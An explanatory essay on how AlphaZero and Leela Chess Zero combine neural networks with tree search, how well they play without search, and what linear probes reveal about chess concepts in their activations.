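# Do self-trained game-playing systems represent positional concepts, and how could we tell?

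## How self-trained game systems choose a move

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It then beat a leading program in each game. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess program that uses the same method. Both programs combine a neural network with a tree search. The network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, takes a position as input and outputs an evaluation of it. The search plays out possible continuations and runs the network on the new positions it reaches.

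Chess players describe AlphaZero's games in terms they usually reserve for strong human players. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, quoted in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), saw a "very human sense of consistent purpose" in them. Researchers disagree about what in the program, if anything, corresponds to that description. The network may represent abstract concepts, such as a lasting weakness in the opponent's pawns, or the program's strength may come from search combined with a very large stock of patterns.

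*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the division between search and judgement to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and finds it again in Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In this design, a search function looks ahead and an evaluation function scores the positions where the search stops. Classical search follows the minimax rule, which assumes that each side will choose its best move, and it tries every move because a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, instead samples continuations and deliberately leaves some out. AlphaZero adopted this kind of search and replaced the human-written evaluation function with a learned one.

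### Self-play and the two outputs

A forward pass runs a position s through the network once and produces two outputs, usually written (p, v) = f(s). The policy head, one of the network's two output stages, produces p, a probability for each legal move. The value head, the other stage, produces v, a number between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win) that predicts how the game will end.

Training begins with random parameters, so the first games are nonsense. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the loop that follows. The program plays both sides of a game and spends 800 simulations of tree search on each move. The rules settle the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Each position that the training draws from the game then carries two targets: the result z, and the probabilities π that the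 search gave to the moves. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term falls as the value head gets better at predicting results. The other falls as the policy head's probabilities approach those of the search. The updated network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. In chess, AlphaZero went through 44 million games and 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each, in about nine hours on several thousand specialised chips.

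The network was given no human games or list of chess ideas. Its input records where the pieces stand in the current position and the seven before it, whose turn it is, castling rights, repetitions and two move counters. If the trained network contains anything like king safety, it learned the concept because doing so helped it predict game results or the move probabilities produced by the search.

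### How the tree search uses the network

A search builds a tree whose root is the position on the board. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, divides each simulation into four phases. In selection, the program moves down the existing tree, choosing one move at each position. In expansion, it adds the first position it reaches outside the tree. In evaluation, it takes the value head's number for that position. In backup, it goes back along the path, using that number to update the averages.

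Everything depends on the rule for selection. For each move a the tree stores a visit count N(a), the average value Q(a) of the simulations that went through it, and the prior P(a), which is the policy head's probability. As Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, write it out, the program follows the move with the highest score, where

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

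Q(a) is high for moves that have turned out well so far. The other term is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves that the policy head favours and shrinks each time the search visits the move. The same rule applies on the opponent's turns, but from the opponent's side.

The constant c determines how long the prior can outweigh the evidence from the search, and in some programs it varies. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) uses the version from MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero, in which c equals 1.25 + log((N + 19,653) / 19,652) after N visits, so c is 1.29 after 800 visits and about 5.2 after a million.

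As an example of the rule, with invented numbers, suppose c is 1 and White has two candidate moves. The policy head gives a prior of 0.80 to capturing a pawn with the queen and 0.20 to moving a rook to an open file. The search also needs a value for moves it has not yet tried, which programs set differently. KataGo, a Go program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), sets it somewhat below the value of the position before the move. This example uses zero, the value of a draw.

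On the first simulation neither move has a bonus, so the search picks the capture, which has the higher prior. The value head evaluates the resulting position at +0.30 for White, who is a pawn up. The next simulation follows the capture again and goes one move further, to a black reply that traps the queen. The value head evaluates that position at −0.60. Suppose all later visits to the capture also return −0.60, and all visits to the rook move return +0.10.

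| Simulation | Score of capture | Score of rook move | Move followed | Value returned | Visits so far (capture, rook) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | capture | +0.30 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | capture | −0.60 | 2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.28 | rook | +0.10 | 2, 1 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.27 | capture | −0.60 | 3, 1 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | rook | +0.10 | 3, 2 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.25 | rook | +0.10 | 3, 3 |
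| 7 | 0.19 | 0.22 | rook | +0.10 | 3, 4 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.21 | capture | −0.60 | 4, 4 |
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.21 | rook | +0.10 | 4, 5 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | rook | +0.10 | 4, 6 |

In a match, AlphaZero plays the most visited move, so after ten simulations it would move the rook. After 800 simulations with the same values, the capture would have received only about 4 per cent of the visits. Grill and colleagues show that, in general, the prior's influence falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of simulations, so the choice depends increasingly on the average values.

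Both heads were wrong about the capture at first. The search then ran the same network on the position one move later, where the queen was already trapped, and the value head rated that position as bad. So even when search clearly overrules the network's first evaluation, the correction depends partly on the network.

Real searches work the same way on a larger scale. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the journal version of the AlphaZero work, Silver, Hubert and colleagues show successive states of one search from a game against the chess program Stockfish, from a hundred simulations up to a million. The search examines advancing the c-pawn, among other moves, but AlphaZero eventually advances the d-pawn. The averaging in Q matters here too, because a learned evaluation makes odd mistakes. Minimax carries the largest of them straight to the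 root, whereas Silver and colleagues argue in the 2017 paper that averaging over many positions tends to cancel them out.

### How search results enter the network

After the ten simulations above, the visit counts are 4 and 6. Dividing each by the total gives 0.4 and 0.6, which become the training target π for the position. The policy head's original output was 0.8 and 0.2. Training moves that output towards the target, so the rook move starts with a higher prior the next time a similar position arises, and the search can use its simulations for something else.

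*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues' paper on AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, calls the search a "policy improvement operator" because it usually turns a set of move probabilities into a better one. Training moves the network's probabilities toward the better set, and the search then improves on those. A forum essay, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, describes the end point of this process as a fixed point of the operator, where searching would no longer change the network's move probabilities.

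This makes it hard to separate what the network has learned from what search found. Suppose someone runs the trained network alone on the position with the poisoned pawn, and it ranks the rook move first. No search took place, but the preference came from thousands of earlier searches. The network may have stored something close to this position, learned a general feature, such as that a queen with few retreat squares is in danger, or even computed the trapping reply within the forward pass. The output is the same in all these cases, and the training history doesn't distinguish them, because the loss function rewards only a match with the search's probabilities.

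The transfer is also incomplete. Grill and colleagues point out that the target improves only for moves the search has tried at least once. The search may need a very large number of simulations before it tries a move with a tiny prior, so training may not correct the policy head when it underrates a good move. AlphaZero adds random noise to the prior so that neglected moves are occasionally tried. In the version trained for *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), noise makes up a quarter of the prior during self-play. Visit counts are also a coarse target when simulations are few. Grill and colleagues propose computing the target directly from the average values, and *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) explains that their formula finds the probabilities at which all moves would have the same score.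 The scores in the table move closer together, but ten visits are too few to make them equal.

### Positional concepts, tactics and handcrafted evaluation

A tactic is a short forcing sequence that wins material or the game. For example, a white knight moves to c7, where nothing can capture it, and attacks both the black king on e8 and the rook on a8. The king has to move, and the knight takes the rook. A system can find this by searching three half-moves ahead, without evaluating anything else on the board.

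A positional concept is a lasting feature of a position that matters even when it offers no immediate gain. Suppose Black has a pawn on d5 and none on the neighbouring files. Only pieces can defend it, and no pawn can attack a white knight on d4, directly in front of it. White may win the pawn thirty moves later, win elsewhere because Black's pieces are tied to defending it, or not win at all. A player who calls the pawn weak is summarising many possible continuations without having calculated them.

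What counts as positional depends partly on how far ahead the search looks. A weak pawn matters only because of what can eventually happen to it, so a search with unlimited time would need no concept of weakness. But even enormous searches can misjudge some features, such as a fortress, a set-up that the stronger side cannot break however much extra material it has. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) report a game in which Leela built a fortress against Stockfish. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still rated the position at +7, which normally means an easy win. Their largest network gave a draw a probability of 76 per cent in a single forward pass. They chose the example to illustrate their network's strengths, so it does not show how often this happens.

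Older chess programs stated their positional concepts outright. The evaluation function of Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero played, describes each position by a list of features. As Silver and colleagues list them in 2017, these include:

- the value of the pieces and imbalances between them
- bonuses for particular pieces on particular squares
- mobility and trapped pieces
- pawn structure
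- king safety
- outposts (advanced squares that enemy pawns cannot attack) and the bishop pair

Each feature has a weight, set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the evaluation is the weighted sum. Many features have separate values for the middlegame and the endgame. The program uses the sum only in "quiet" positions, with no captures or checks pending, and runs an extra search to resolve those before it evaluates. Stockfish's designers thus built the distinction between tactics and positional judgement into the program. Most leading engines have since replaced the handwritten sum with a small, fast neural network, as Monroe and Chalmers note, so Stockfish 8 is now obsolete as a player.

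AlphaZero's value head outputs a single number with "no explicitly-stated intermediate steps", in the words of the chess news site ChessBase, whereas Stockfish 8 names and scores each part of its evaluation. McGrath and colleagues used those scores as definitions of human concepts to look for in AlphaZero. This makes the search precise, but "king safety" then means what one formula computes, which is narrower than what a grandmaster means by it.

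AlphaZero, which used a learned evaluation and a selective search, played Stockfish, which used a handwritten evaluation and a much larger search. In their first match, of 100 games, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million and did not lose a game. Critics objected to the time limit of one minute a move, but a rematch at three hours a game seemed to make that objection obsolete, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), a report on the site Chess.com. AlphaZero won 155 of the rematch's 1,000 games and lost 6, examining 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million.

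AlphaZero searches about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, but that does not show that it relies on understanding in place of calculation. Each of its evaluations takes far more arithmetic than one of Stockfish's, and the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so positions per second do not measure total computation. At 80,000 positions a second, AlphaZero still searches nearly five million for a one-minute move. Silver and colleagues also point to games in which AlphaZero gave up pieces for long-term advantage, and suggest that its evaluation is more fluid and sensitive to context than a rule-based one. That may well be right, but AlphaZero also used a search of this size to choose each of those sacrifices.

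### Looking inside the network

Researchers cannot tell from games alone whether a network represents positional concepts, so they also examine what happens between its input and its outputs. The network works in layers, each of which transforms the result of the one before. The numbers that a layer computes for a given position are its activations, and they have no labels to show what they represent. The AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied has 20 such layers before the two heads, each with 16,384 activations, or 256 for every square of the board.

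A probe is a small model trained to predict a concept from those activations. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the side to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, or Stockfish's score for mobility. If a simple probe predicts the number well on positions it was not trained on, the layer carries that information in an accessible form. Good predictions do not show that the policy and value heads use the information, because a probe detects only correlation.

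The question about self-trained systems is which judgements the network already contains before tree search begins, how it represents them, and whether they determine the moves it plays.

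## How well the networks play without search

The most direct way to find out what a network has learned apart from its search is to turn the search off and let it play. Judgement without search means playing from one forward pass for each position evaluated, without exploring what follows. Researchers test two versions. In policy play, the program runs the current position through the network once and makes the move the policy head rates most probable. In value play, it runs the value head on the position after each legal move and picks the move whose resulting position the value head rates worst for the opponent.

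Value play is a borderline case of playing without search. It takes 20 to 30 forward passes per move, and Monroe and Chalmers say it emulates a search of depth one. The program evaluates the position after its own move but not after the opponent's reply. Both versions would therefore take the poisoned pawn in the earlier invented example, where Black's reply is the refutation. On puzzles, value play is typically about 150 rating points stronger than policy play, according to Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024).

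Those points are on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent, and one rated 400 points above about 91 per cent. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of players, which matters for several of the numbers below.

### A network trained to imitate Stockfish

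The best-known experiment on chess without search trained networks to predict Stockfish's evaluations instead of using self-play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position. This gave them 15.3 billion data points, each with a position, a move and Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, to predict the estimate. The largest had 270 million parameters. The program plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

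In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, this program reached a Lichess rating of 2895 over 174 games against humans, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two pools of players may be poorly calibrated against each other, that people resign lost positions where programs would play on, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that the program often gave up material for long-term pressure, and that most of its losses to programs came from a single tactical blunder in each game. In one game it made a piece sacrifice that Stockfish evaluated as unsound, and won after its human opponent blundered six moves later. Its higher rating against humans is therefore probably due in part to how hard its moves are for people to answer quickly.

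Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the term in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. They point out that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested any of these searchless networks at classical time controls, where players have hours.

The network was also weaker than Stockfish, the engine it imitated. In a tournament among the programs in the study, the network had a rating of 2299 and Stockfish, with 50 milliseconds per legal move, had a rating of 2711, so the network should score about 9 per cent against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether a larger network would close the gap.

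### Leela and AlphaZero with the search switched off

The same tournament included two self-trained systems, each with and without search. Each percentage is the share of 10,000 Lichess puzzles in which the program found every move of the solution.

| System | Policy play | Value play | Tree search, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 (56.1%) | 1992 (82.0%) | 2470 (95.6%) |
| Leela | 2292 (88.6%) | 2418 (95.9%) | 2858 (99.6%) |

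Search makes these systems much stronger. Leela with 400 simulations should score about 96 per cent against its own policy head. But Leela choosing moves with its value head, without tree search, comes within about 50 rating points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so a better network can make up for most of the strength lost by removing a modest search.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest ratings for a Leela network at a search budget of one. On a scale tied to the 2299 rating of Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, the Leela network rated 2374 for policy play and 2466 for value play, each with a margin of just under 40 points. These ratings are modestly higher than the 2024 figures for Leela. An older Leela network of about the same size, built from convolutions (filters that combine information from neighbouring squares), reached 2096 and 2168. Ruoss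 and colleagues describe their Leela network as convolutional too, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) identifies it as a transformer, which would fit its higher rating.

Monroe and colleagues trained the 2026 network on a fixed set of self-play games by an earlier Leela network, not on its own games. The earlier network had searched 600 positions per move.

The gap between play with and without search grows as the search budget increases. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an engine trained on limited hardware that rated 1658 on its policy head alone and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that the full Leela engine was rated 3444 on a computer rating list in April 2026, but that list has its own scale, so subtracting 2374 from 3444 would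 be meaningless.

Ratings measure how much strength the networks lose without search, but not in which kinds of position they lose it. Miłosz and colleagues tested the 2026 network's policy without search on forced mates of different lengths, and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move kept the forced mate.

| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

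Longer puzzles offer more chances to go wrong, which explains only part of the decline. Assuming that the position after a correct first move is about as hard as a puzzle one move shorter, the network would find that first move about 99 per cent of the time in a mate in two and about 75 per cent in a mate in five. Miłosz and colleagues found that the correct move ranked second in 71 per cent of the network's failures, so a small search would have a good chance of finding it.

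A network playing without search can miss even a mate in one. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows a position in which the queen can give checkmate on h7. The network gives that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent, so policy play would miss the mate.

### Endgames in which perfect play is known

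In most chess positions nobody knows the best move for certain, so researchers have to measure a network against a stronger engine. Endgames with up to seven pieces, kings included, are an exception, because databases called tablebases list the result of every such position under perfect play by both sides. In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used tablebases to check Leela's moves in endgames with three and four pieces. They left out positions in which every move leads to the same result, and counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

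One study compared a strong Leela network with a weak one taken from very early in training. Each network played using its policy alone and also with 400 search simulations. The study's counts add up as follows.

| | Positions | Weak, policy | Weak, 400 simulations | Strong, policy | Strong, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pieces | 54,031 | 568 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Four pieces | 20,633,233 | 2,061,880 | 171,936 | 47,581 | 714 |
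| Error rate, four pieces | | 10.0% | 0.83% | 0.23% | 0.003% |

Across the four-piece endgames, the strong network without search makes fewer mistakes than the weak network with search. After training, a single forward pass provides most of what a 400-simulation search adds to the weak network. The low error rate somewhat overstates the network's skill, because many of these positions have several moves that preserve the result, and a program can choose one by chance.

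The remaining mistakes are not spread evenly across positions. With a queen against a rook, the strong network's policy head makes mistakes in about 0.15 per cent of won positions but 2 per cent of drawn ones, which are rare in this endgame. Haque and colleagues also sorted the positions by the number of moves to mate. The policy head made mistakes at both short and long distances, whereas the 400-simulation search made them only at long distances. The policy head did worst at distances with few positions.

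Haque and colleagues traced individual mistakes to disagreements between the two heads. In one position the policy head gave a slightly higher probability to a queen move that only draws than to the winning move, but the value head rated the position after the winning move far higher (0.35 against 0.01), and search corrected the choice after a few simulations. In another, both heads rated a king move that gives up the win above the winning move, and search needed about 12,000 simulations to correct the choice. In other positions the policy head was right and search did harm. In one of these, a winning pawn move to d4 had the highest prior, but the value head gave a higher score to the position after a drawing king move. The engine played the king move at budgets up to 1,600 simulations and settled on the pawn move only from about 2,700.

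Policy play and value play would therefore lead to different moves in some of these positions, one right and one wrong. A single rating for "the network without search" leaves out part of what the network has learned, because one output can contain the information needed for the right move even when the other favors a different move.

### From strength to general knowledge

These results invite an argument that the networks hold general knowledge of chess:

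1. The program does not search while it plays.
2. It plays strongly in positions that it did not meet in training.
3. Strong play in new positions without search requires general knowledge of the game.

If all of this is true, the network holds general knowledge of the game.

Playing directly from the policy involves no tree search, but Ruoss and colleagues' program had help from Stockfish in some winning positions. Its training data gave every forced mate a winning chance of 100 per cent, so the network could not tell a quick win from a slow one and sometimes failed to make progress in won positions. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network rated all five as almost certain to win and Stockfish agreed. Goldberg (2024) argues that this contradicts the claim to play without search. It does, but only in positions that are already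 won, so it cannot explain how the network reached them. The Leela and AlphaZero results do not rely on Stockfish's help. A more basic limitation applies to all these results, because turning off the tree search does not change the computation inside the forward pass, which might itself look ahead.

The claim about new positions is well supported for the supervised network. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training set, so stored answers cannot account for its 95.4 per cent success rate. Ruoss and colleagues did observe memorisation when they trained on only 10,000 games. Networks with seven million parameters or more began to overfit, so their predictions kept improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. None of the networks trained on 10 million games did this. However, a position counts as new even if it differs from a training position by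 only one irrelevant pawn move, and a system that copied the move from the most similar training position would still play it correctly.

Together these findings show that the networks do more than store positions with answers attached, and that they can find some good moves without search. It is harder to tell whether strong play *requires* general knowledge.

One objection is that the networks' knowledge is only compressed search. Golderg points out that the searchless program learned from an engine that had searched a great many continuations, so the search took place before the game began. The same objection applies to self-trained systems, since both of their heads learn from games played with search.

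These systems' knowledge came from calculation, so we can't infer that they learned chess by judgement instead. But knowing where the knowledge came from doesn't tell us much about the form it now takes. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network had about 57 training labels for each of its parameters, so it could hardly have stored them separately. It had to learn regularities from which it could reconstruct them, and a regularity that covers many positions may well be a concept. Results on the mate puzzles suggest that this compression preserves short tactics much better than long ones.

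Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve a network beyond what it had learned by imitating search. They had the 2026 Leela network play itself without search for 2,000 training steps, rewarding it only for game results. The best version gained about 17 points, with a margin of 8, and they warn that choosing the best of many versions inflates this figure. The experiment was short and began with a network already trained with search, so it cannot show how far training without search could go.

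The other objection is that the network generalises, but not through broad concepts. It might store a huge number of narrow patterns, each tied to a particular arrangement of pieces, and apply them to new positions, which consist mostly of familiar arrangements. Such a network could earn a high rating, solve most puzzles and play four-piece endgames almost perfectly.

Some evidence fits this picture. Haque and colleagues found the most errors in kinds of position with few examples, although they counted examples in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network also lost about 500 points in a chess variant that shuffles the starting position. But a broad concept learned from too few examples would also fail in rare positions.

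Another result suggests that the networks do more than look up patterns. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while holding the number of parameters fixed, and puzzle accuracy rose from 55 per cent with two layers to 81 per cent with sixteen. If only storage capacity mattered, the extra layers should have made little difference. Four layers did worse than two, but the overall trend suggests that the network benefits from computing in successive steps.

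Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of the Leela network on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but its rating fell by about 260 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. Most positions in a game have no winning tactic to find, and the copy had evidently become worse at playing those. The training may have damaged a general sense of something like king safety, or thousands of separate responses to quiet positions, and the fall in rating is not enough to tell which.

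## Reading human chess concepts from a network's activations

If a network represents king safety in general, something in its activations should vary with how safe the king is. McGrath and colleagues looked for such correspondences in AlphaZero, testing for about 200 human chess concepts in networks saved throughout training. The meaning of their results depends on what they count as a concept and what a probe can detect.

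### What counts as a concept

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. This definition lets a program label a hundred thousand positions without a human judging any of them. In the formulas below, c is the function and z⁰ is the position as the network receives it.

The definition also covers almost any function of a position, even one that assigns each position a random number. McGrath and colleagues use such a function as a control. A concept in this sense doesn't have to help a player win, relate to other concepts or be something a chess player would recognise. It has those qualities only if the researchers choose a function that has them.

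Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces defines a concept more strictly, as a convex region in a space whose dimensions are meaningful qualities, such as hue or temperature. Convex means that anything between two examples of the concept is also an example. Typical examples lie near the centre of the region and marginal ones near the edge.

*Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces* (Banaee and Lowry, 2025) applies the theory of conceptual spaces to chess. Its space has seven dimensions, including material, mobility, pressure on enemy pieces and control of the centre. Regions of this space represent a king attack, a positional sacrifice and domination of space, and each player's game is a path through it. The program recognises a strategy when several positions in a row lie in its region and the path is heading towards the region's centre. In a 1962 game between Tal and Hecht, White's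 path stayed in the king-attack region for three moves after move 15, where expert annotations also describe an attack. Banaee and Lowry drew the regions by hand and demonstrate recognition on two games, so this is a proposal about what strategic concepts are and not yet a tested method.

Their account includes things that a single number for a single position leaves out, such as how typical a case is and how an idea develops over several moves, and a probe tests little of this. A successful linear yes-or-no probe does not show that the network arranges positions by qualities such as pressure or control. The probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary, so everything on one side forms a convex region, but the dimensions of that space are thousands of unlabelled activations.

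### How a probe works

For each concept, each layer l and each saved version of the network, McGrath and colleagues train a separate probe:

g(zˡ) = w · zˡ + b

Here zˡ is the list of 16,384 activations at that layer, w is a list of as many weights, and b is a constant. The probe is a weighted sum, and so it is called linear. For yes-or-no concepts, it passes the sum through the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns it into a probability. Training leaves the chess network unchanged and looks for the weights that minimise

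average of (g(zˡ) − c(z⁰))² + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The first part measures the probe's error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero so that the probe can use only a small share of the activations. Without the penalty, the probe has so many weights that it could fit chance patterns in its training positions. The number λ sets the penalty's strength, and the researchers choose it by testing several values on separate positions.

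Another reason the probe has to be simple is that a powerful one could learn to work out king safety from the piece locations, and its success would then not be evidence that AlphaZero represents king safety.

McGrath and colleagues score the probes on positions not used in training. For concepts with a range of values, the score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Suppose the true mobility scores of four positions are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and a probe predicts 1, 2, 4 and 5. Its squared errors add up to 2. Predicting the average of 3 every time would give squared errors of 20, so r² is 1 − 2/20, or 0.9. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers use equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0. A probe that is right 90 per cent of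 the time scores 0.8.

A score needs something to compare it with. McGrath and colleagues use two main controls:

- **Probing the raw input.** If a probe reads a concept equally well from z⁰, the network's computation has not made the concept any easier to read.
- **Probing random targets.** If a probe could predict random numbers assigned to the positions, it would be separating arbitrary points and not detecting a concept. These probes score zero throughout the network.

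In the 2022 journal version of the study, McGrath and colleagues add the untrained network as another baseline. Even with random weights, its layers expand the 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 activations, and this expansion alone can make some concepts easier to read.

None of these comparisons can show that the network created information about a concept. Every concept in the study is a function of the position, so the input already determines its value. Processing can preserve or lose information about something but never add to it, a result known as the data processing inequality. A reversibly scrambled photograph contains as much information as the original, although a person will find the original much easier to understand.

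A rising score can show that the network has made the information easier to read. For example, a white bishop attacks a black queen along the diagonal from b2 to g7 only if the bishop is on b2, the queen is on g7, and the squares between them are empty. A weighted sum of the input adds one amount for the bishop and another for the queen, but it cannot make one count only when the other is present. If an early layer computes that the bishop attacks the queen and stores the result in one activation, a weighted sum of that layer's activations can read it directly. A low score on the input and a high score in a later layer are therefore evidence that the network did some of this computation.

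Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the comparison into a formula. The floor is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs already allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

(r² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For a concept computed from the position, the ceiling is 1. A probe with an r² of 0.75 covers about 72 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling if the floor is 0.1, but only about 38 per cent if the floor is 0.6. So the same raw score can be strong evidence for one concept and weak evidence for another. Garg compared four well-known claims about what language models represent with what the input text alone could predict. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

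### What the probes found in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation function, many of them versions of the same term for different sides and phases of the game. They wrote another 116 themselves, covering features such as forks, pins, open files and passed pawns. The positions came from 100,000 human games. They generally trained each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000, and they probed all 20 layers (residual blocks) at many points during a million training steps. Because they used the same human positions throughout, any change in score had to come from a change in the network, not in the kind of games it was playing.

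From training step 64,000 onwards, Stockfish's total score could be predicted from the network's activations after 10 layers with an r² above 0.75. The r² was very low early in training, began to climb after step 16,000 and levelled off around step 128,000. Prediction scores for many other concepts began to rise near step 32,000. In the trained network, scores typically increased over the first layers and stayed flat after about the tenth. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either select a move or compute features that weren't among the concepts tested.

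Some of the increase with depth comes from the network's design. Its convolutions combine information from neighbouring squares only, so a bishop's path across the board takes several layers to compute. The researchers also saw this gradual computation when they broke the activations down into recurring patterns without specifying any concepts. One pattern in the first layer marked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and later layers extended these to longer moves. A pattern in the third layer counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square. The researchers could not interpret most of the patterns in later layers.

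In well-trained networks, several concepts became harder to read in the later layers. The scores for threats, imbalance (an adjustment for particular combinations of pieces) and Stockfish's material evaluation peaked in an early layer and then dropped, so probing only the last layer would have missed the peak. The network may use this information to compute something else and then discard it, or it may keep it in a form that a weighted sum can't read.

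Even for the simplest material concept, the results depend heavily on the probe. The difference in material between the players, counted with fixed piece values, is a weighted sum of the input, so a linear probe without a sparsity penalty could compute it perfectly from the raw board. McGrath and colleagues' probe could not, because its penalty discourages using the hundreds of weights needed to count every piece on every square. Its score improved only as the network trained and in deeper layers. This improvement shows that the network gathers the material balance into a few activations, but not that it computes anything more complex than a weighted sum.

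McGrath and colleagues also found a pattern in the probe's largest errors when predicting Stockfish's total score from the tenth layer. Among the worst 0.05 per cent of predictions, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did in 12 positions, and White could capture Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such a capture because the program resolves captures by searching before it evaluates. AlphaZero's search may run the value head on a position halfway through an exchange, so its network benefits from detecting that a queen is about to be captured. The researchers report that this was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried.

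They also asked how human concepts relate to the network's output. They calculated the concepts from the board and fitted a formula to the value head's prediction v:

v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

where c is a list of concept values and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Using only the differences in the number of each piece, the weights converged on roughly the values that beginners learn, with a queen worth about nine pawns. They then used six of Stockfish's terms, scaled so that their weights were comparable. Material mattered first. In the journal version, its weight differed clearly from zero by step 2,000, while the weights of king safety, threats and mobility did so only after step 8,000 and grew substantially from step 32,000. The two versions of the study disagree about space, a measure of safe squares in the centre. The 2021 version has it emerging late, and the journal version has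 it emerging as early as material.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, found a similar order in AlphaZero's games before he saw these results. He compared networks from different points in training, using 100 games for each pair. The network from step 16,000 misjudged material in complex positions and lost all 100 games to the one from step 32,000. The main improvement by step 64,000 was in king safety, and by step 128,000 the network was much better at judging which attacks would succeed.

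A second training run produced very similar concept scores, but the runs differed in their openings. In one well-known position of the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, one trained network gave a knight move a 93 per cent probability, while another gave it less than 6 per cent. Many players now consider that move and its main rival equally good, so networks can apparently develop much the same readable concepts and still give high probability to different moves.

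### Positional and tactical concepts

McGrath and colleagues do not sort their concepts into positional and tactical ones, but most fit one group or the other. Stockfish's threats score mixes the two, though it depends largely on pieces that one side can attack or capture soon.

| Group | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | A possible capture of the queen, a threat of mate in one | High accuracy, with mate threats becoming easier to read throughout the network |
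| Mostly tactical | Stockfish's threats score | Fairly low accuracy, peaking in an early layer and then falling |
| Positional, king and pieces | Stockfish's king safety and mobility scores | A sharp rise around step 32,000 |
| Positional, pawns | Pawns on the same colour of square as the bishop | Low accuracy even at best, and a few concepts near zero |

The concepts read most clearly from the activations are specific facts about the next move or two. Attempts to read concepts involving pawns fail disproportionately often, which matters because pawn structure is the standard example of a lasting positional feature.

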